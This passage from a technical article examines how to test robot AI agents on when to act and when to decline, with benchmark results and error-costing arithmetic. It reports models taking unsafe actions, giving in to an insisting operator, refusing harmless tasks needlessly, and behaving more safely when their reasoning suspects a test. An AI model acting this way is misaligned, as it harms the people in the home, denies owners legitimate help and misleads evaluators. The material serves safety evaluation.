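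Yeke and colleagues followed in May 2026 with RoboAbstention, a set of 6,069 instructions for robots that handle objects, each paired with a photograph. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result and declined 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, declined 16.5%. Extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% without reasoning and 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues think longer deliberation may lead a model to construct a workaround instead of stopping. The most common failure they found in the full-size GPT-5.4, with 964 cases, was picking one plausible object without asking.

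On a subset of 1,000 RoboAbstention instructions, the robotics model's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6% when the prompt described when to abstain and gave examples. However, the prompt named the benchmark's own eight categories, and the benchmark contains only instructions that a robot should decline. An agent that refused every instruction would score 100%, so the 93.6% doesn't show whether the robot would still carry out instructions it should follow.

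AbstainEQA includes answerable questions, so it can reveal this problem. Wu and colleagues gave a detailed prompt of the same kind to an agent that explores a home before answering. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 27% to 99.5%, but their figures imply that it declined 367 of the 368 questions in that test, including all 184 answerable ones.

RoboAbstention also counts some harmless behaviour as failure. About one instruction in six (957 of 6,069) has a false premise, such as an order to turn off a monitor that is already off. A robot that tries to comply will at worst turn the monitor on and have to press the button again. A plan to search for a missing object and then pick it up also counts as a failure, although searching is often the right response to missing evidence.

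Neither benchmark weights errors by harm. In AbstainEQA, an agent loses as much credit for calling a painting beautiful as for saying that a floor it has never seen is dry.

### Newer models in dangerous scenes

The models tested in these two benchmarks were out of date by late 2026. Most results for newer models come from tests that give them dangerous orders. These results are only partly comparable, because recognising a danger is a different skill from noticing an ambiguity.

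*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve vision-language models controlling a simulated arm in 91 scenes where carrying out the order would do harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door, and in 12 safe scenes with similar actions. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Called the order risky when asked | Refused it when controlling the arm | Caused harm | Completed the safe tasks |
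|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

All five models recognised most of the dangers when asked, but refused less often once they controlled the arm. Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm of all twelve models because it could hardly do anything, even the safe tasks, so without the last column it would look like the safest.

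*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) kept the tasks and available information the same but varied the model's role. Across six models, dangerous orders led to the unsafe action 14% of the time when the model advised an imaginary robot in a chat and 47% of the time when it controlled a simulated arm. The three models with downloadable weights account for the increase, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. Designers should therefore test the model while it controls the robot, using the prompt, cameras and skills it will have in people's homes.

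The two safest models in Alt's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, acted unsafely in at most 10% of episodes in any setting. But when they controlled the robot continuously, they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks undone, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. Some of these tasks failed because the simulated arm couldn't reach something, so the figures overstate the models' caution.

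### Putting a price on each error

Suppose a household makes 1,000 requests, of which the robot should decline 100. Agent A wrongly acts on 40 of those 100 and needlessly declines 20 of the other 900. Agent B wrongly acts on only 10 but needlessly declines 270. B would score higher on a test containing only requests the robot should decline (90% to 60%), but A would score higher on accuracy over all 1,000 requests (94% to 72%).

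To decide which agent is better, the designer has to price the errors. Let a needless decline cost 1 and a justified decline cost nothing. If a wrong action costs 20, the totals are

A: 40 × 20 + 20 = 820

B: 10 × 20 + 270 = 470

and B is cheaper. If a wrong action costs 5, A is cheaper, at 220 against 320. The agents are equally good when a wrong action costs 250/30, or about 8.3 needless declines.

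Which agent is better also depends on the mix of requests. If the robot should decline only 10 requests in 1,000 and both agents keep the same error rates, A wrongly acts on 4 and needlessly declines 22, while B wrongly acts on 1 and needlessly declines 297. B would now be the better choice only if a wrong action were at least about 92 times as bad as needlessly declining. A benchmark in which half the cases call for declining therefore favours agents that are too cautious for most homes. Testers still need many cases that call for declining to measure the rate of wrong actions precisely, but they should weight the results by how common each kind of request is in use.

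A single penalty for all wrong actions is also too coarse. If A's 40 errors all involve mugs, with a penalty of 5 each, and B's 10 errors all involve medicine, with a penalty of 2,000 each, A's total is 220 and B's is 20,270.

Because the most harmful errors are rare, a weighted total can look better than it should. If a robot makes no mistakes in 300 medicine handovers, its measured penalty is zero. But its true error rate could still be 1%, which would mean an expected penalty of 20 per handover. Along with the total, testers should report the number of trials and the highest plausible error rate for each class of action.

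### Scoring against a stated confidence target

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues (2025) found this scoring in nine of the ten benchmarks they examined in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

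The penalty for an error is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The paper lists 2 points for 0.75, which appears to be a mistake. These are the same odds as in Chow's rule, so an agent maximizes its score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

Suppose a robot acts on 80 of 100 orders and gets 74 right. At a target of 0.5, it scores 74 − 6, or 68. At a target of 0.9, the same behaviour scores 74 − (6 × 9), or 20. If the robot responded to the higher target by declining 15 more orders, 10 that it would have got right and 5 that it would have got wrong, it would score 64 − (1 × 9), or 55. Declining every order scores zero, so a robot with a negative score would do better to decline them all.

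A designer can run the same test at several targets to see whether the agent adjusts to them. Its actions should be right for 80% to 90% of the orders that it accepts at a target of 0.8 but declines at 0.9. This check is stricter than requiring at least 90% of all its actions to be right at a target of 0.9, because easy orders can raise the overall accuracy.

Language models can learn to follow a confidence target, though not yet precisely. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on written questions with the target in the prompt. Earlier attempts had produced models that ignored the target. He and colleagues traced this to a common training method that rescales rewards within each group of answers, which in most groups cancelled the difference between a small penalty and a large one. After they removed that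 step and reduced the largest penalties, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among the answers from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores how bad each error is. They regard penalties based on real harm as ideal but impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and its users. The maker of a particular robot knows a good deal about both, so it can set a confidence target of 0.8 for fetching mugs and 0.99 for pouring hot water. A wrong mug then loses 4 points and a bad pour loses 99. If questions are equally disruptive in both tasks, a point is worth one avoided question in each, so the maker can add the scores together.

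### Matched requests

A good test set pairs each order that the robot should decline with a similar one that it should carry out. The wording needs to be similar enough that a model can't tell from the words alone which one to decline. Wu and colleagues trained a model on their own examples, and it learned to decline 83% of the unanswerable questions. It did just as well when they replaced the images with random ones, and a simple program that looked only at the words caught 85%. The trained model was relying on words such as "who", which are more common in unanswerable questions.

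Testers can prevent this by using the same words in different scenes. "What shape is the mirror?" has an answer in a room with one mirror but needs a follow-up question in a room with several. Testers can also keep the scene and change the words, for example by asking for "the metal can" instead of "the can". If the agent has to get both halves of a pair right to earn a point, it gains nothing by always refusing or always obeying.

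Alt added versions of the dangerous scenes that offered a safe way to do the job. For example, the robot could put a knife on a clear strip of worktop when the only other free space was a child's toy box. When the models continuously controlled the robot, Claude Fable 5.2 took the safe option in 53% of these episodes. The two GPT models took it in 16% and declined in 84%, which was safe but left the job undone.

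The test should also continue after the first refusal. Alt had a scripted operator insist up to three times without adding information about the hazard. In 220 episodes of continuous control, Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original unsafe order only twice, but in another 54 episodes it refused at first and then gave in when the operator insisted. A test that ended at the first refusal would have missed those 54.

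Tests with missing objects need a different score, because a robot that reports "not found" from the doorway may be right by luck. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses navigation instructions that send an agent to a room for an object that isn't there. Its score combines whether the agent reached the room, how much of the room it explored, and whether it made the right decision. Several existing methods often gave up too early.

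Whoever writes the robot's prompt shouldn't see the test cases, or the prompt may list the test's categories. Testers should also repeat part of the test with the prompt's options in a different order, since layout alone can change how often a model refuses.

### Staged physical trials

Most safety tests for robot agents take place in household simulators, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Simulators can run thousands of trials, but they leave out many of the things that go wrong in a real kitchen. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested the same five unsafe tasks as text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The robot and the simulator used the same software interface, so their results were directly comparable.

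*HazardArena* (2026) reports trials in which a real robot arm received matched safe and unsafe orders, with 100 trials per condition. After training only on safe tasks, the arm completed 39.6% of the unsafe orders. When the researchers added examples of refusal to the training, it completed 0.4%. Its success on safe orders barely changed (46.0% before and 47.4% after), so the arm had not simply stopped working. The 0.4% represents two completed orders in 500 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. The trials also used only five unsafe orders, so they are weak evidence of how the arm would respond to others.

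Testers should count a decline only if the robot stayed still, asked a question, or carried out its planned fallback. A robot that reaches for a hot pan and misses has failed the task but has not declined it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) gave eight robot-action models orders that conflicted with the scene. The models completed fewer tasks, but they often kept moving towards the target much as before.

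A maker could move from simulation to people's homes in four stages:

1. Run the matched requests in a simulator, with added sensor faults, and fix whatever goes wrong often.
2. Repeat them on a real robot at reduced speed, with a doll in place of the child, lukewarm water in the kettle and empty pill boxes. A person holds a stop button, and each press counts as a wrong action unless a review shows that the robot was right.
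3. Place the robot in a few homes, where it acts alone only on low-harm requests. For the rest, the software records what it would have done, and a person decides.
4. Allow each class of action separately, once it has passed enough trials. The robot may fetch mugs long before it pours tea, because hot water needs far more error-free trials.

Good results in these trials may still overstate safety, because some models behave better when their reasoning mentions that they might be in a test. In Alt's experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning raised this possibility, and in 39% of the others.

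### Checking each type of action

An overall error rate can hide an almost complete failure on one kind of task. In the household scenes that Chang and colleagues built, GPT-6 Astra never caused harm when the danger was a flame, a hot pan or hot water touching a person or animal. But when told to put medicine or a cleaning product beside food, or within reach of a baby or kitten, it did so 95% of the time. Those scenes account for about two-thirds of the harmful episodes behind its overall harm rate of 39.2%.

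The designer should also weight these errors by how much harm they could cause. A closed bottle beside an apple is much less dangerous than a knife against a baby's skin, but each counts as one harmful episode in that test. The bottle is still a risk, because a child may find it hours later.

### Near misses and needless declines in use

Serious injuries should be too rare to guide the choice of threshold, but near misses are more common. For example, an owner grabs the robot's arm, a late check halts it, a barcode scanner rejects a box, or a driver turns back from a desert track. If people and devices catch nine out of ten errors, there will be nine near misses for every error that gets through.

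For each near miss, the log should include the order, the type of action, the confidence score, the threshold at the time, the sensor readings and what happened next. Somebody also has to act on the log. In Hickory, a resident had reported the collapsed bridge two years before Philip Paxson drove off it.

Some errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, are never recorded as near misses because nobody notices them. Staff should therefore also review a random sample of ordinary actions, with the owner's permission.

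Needless declines are harder to detect because the robot didn't act. If the robot records which can it would have picked and then asks the owner, the reply shows whether that choice was right, and so whether the question was needless. Refusals usually get no such reply, so reviewers have to judge a sample of them by hand.

With these records, the maker can check a threshold. Suppose the threshold for mugs is 0.8. When the robot asks because its score was just below 0.8, its first choice should be right nearly 80% of the time. If owners confirm 95% of those choices, the robot is asking too often. If only 60% of its actions just above the threshold are right, it is acting too readily. In both cases the score may be at fault, and recalibrating it may be better than moving the threshold. About 200 cases near the threshold are enough to estimate the share of correct choices to within six percentage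 points. For medicine, this check would take far too many cases, so the maker has to rely more on near misses and staged errors.

### Signs that a threshold is wrong

| Sign after release | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Owners often stop the robot or undo its work, and its scores were just above the threshold | The threshold is too low for that action | Raise it for that class |
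| Wrong actions have very high scores | The score misses this kind of error | Block the action or add a separate check, because a higher threshold won't help |
| Replies nearly always confirm the robot's first choice | The threshold is too high, or people have stopped listening | Check whether people are reading the options |
| Owners stop giving the robot a particular job | The robot asks too much, or does the job badly | Compare its declines and errors on that job |
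| Many robots or cars decline at once | Conditions have changed, or they share a fault | Find the common cause and send one answer to all of them |

If the robot offers choices in a random order, it is fairly simple to check whether people are listening. An attentive owner should pick the first option about as often as the second. If owners pick the first option 80% of the time, their replies are poor evidence of what they want, and the robot shouldn't rely on those replies for anything dangerous.

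Makers can easily overreact to small error counts. If a fleet performs 1,000 risky actions a month with a true error rate of one in 1,000, it will have no errors in about 37% of months and three or more in about 8%. A month without errors is therefore no reason to lower the threshold. After a serious error, a maker can raise the threshold at once while it investigates, provided that declining to act is safe. It should lower the threshold only when enough cases just below the current one have turned out right.

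The maker has to repeat the matched tests whenever the model, prompt or camera changes. It can also replay logged requests through the new version before release. If the old version asked about a pill box and the new version would hand it over without asking, a person should review that case before any robot gets the update.
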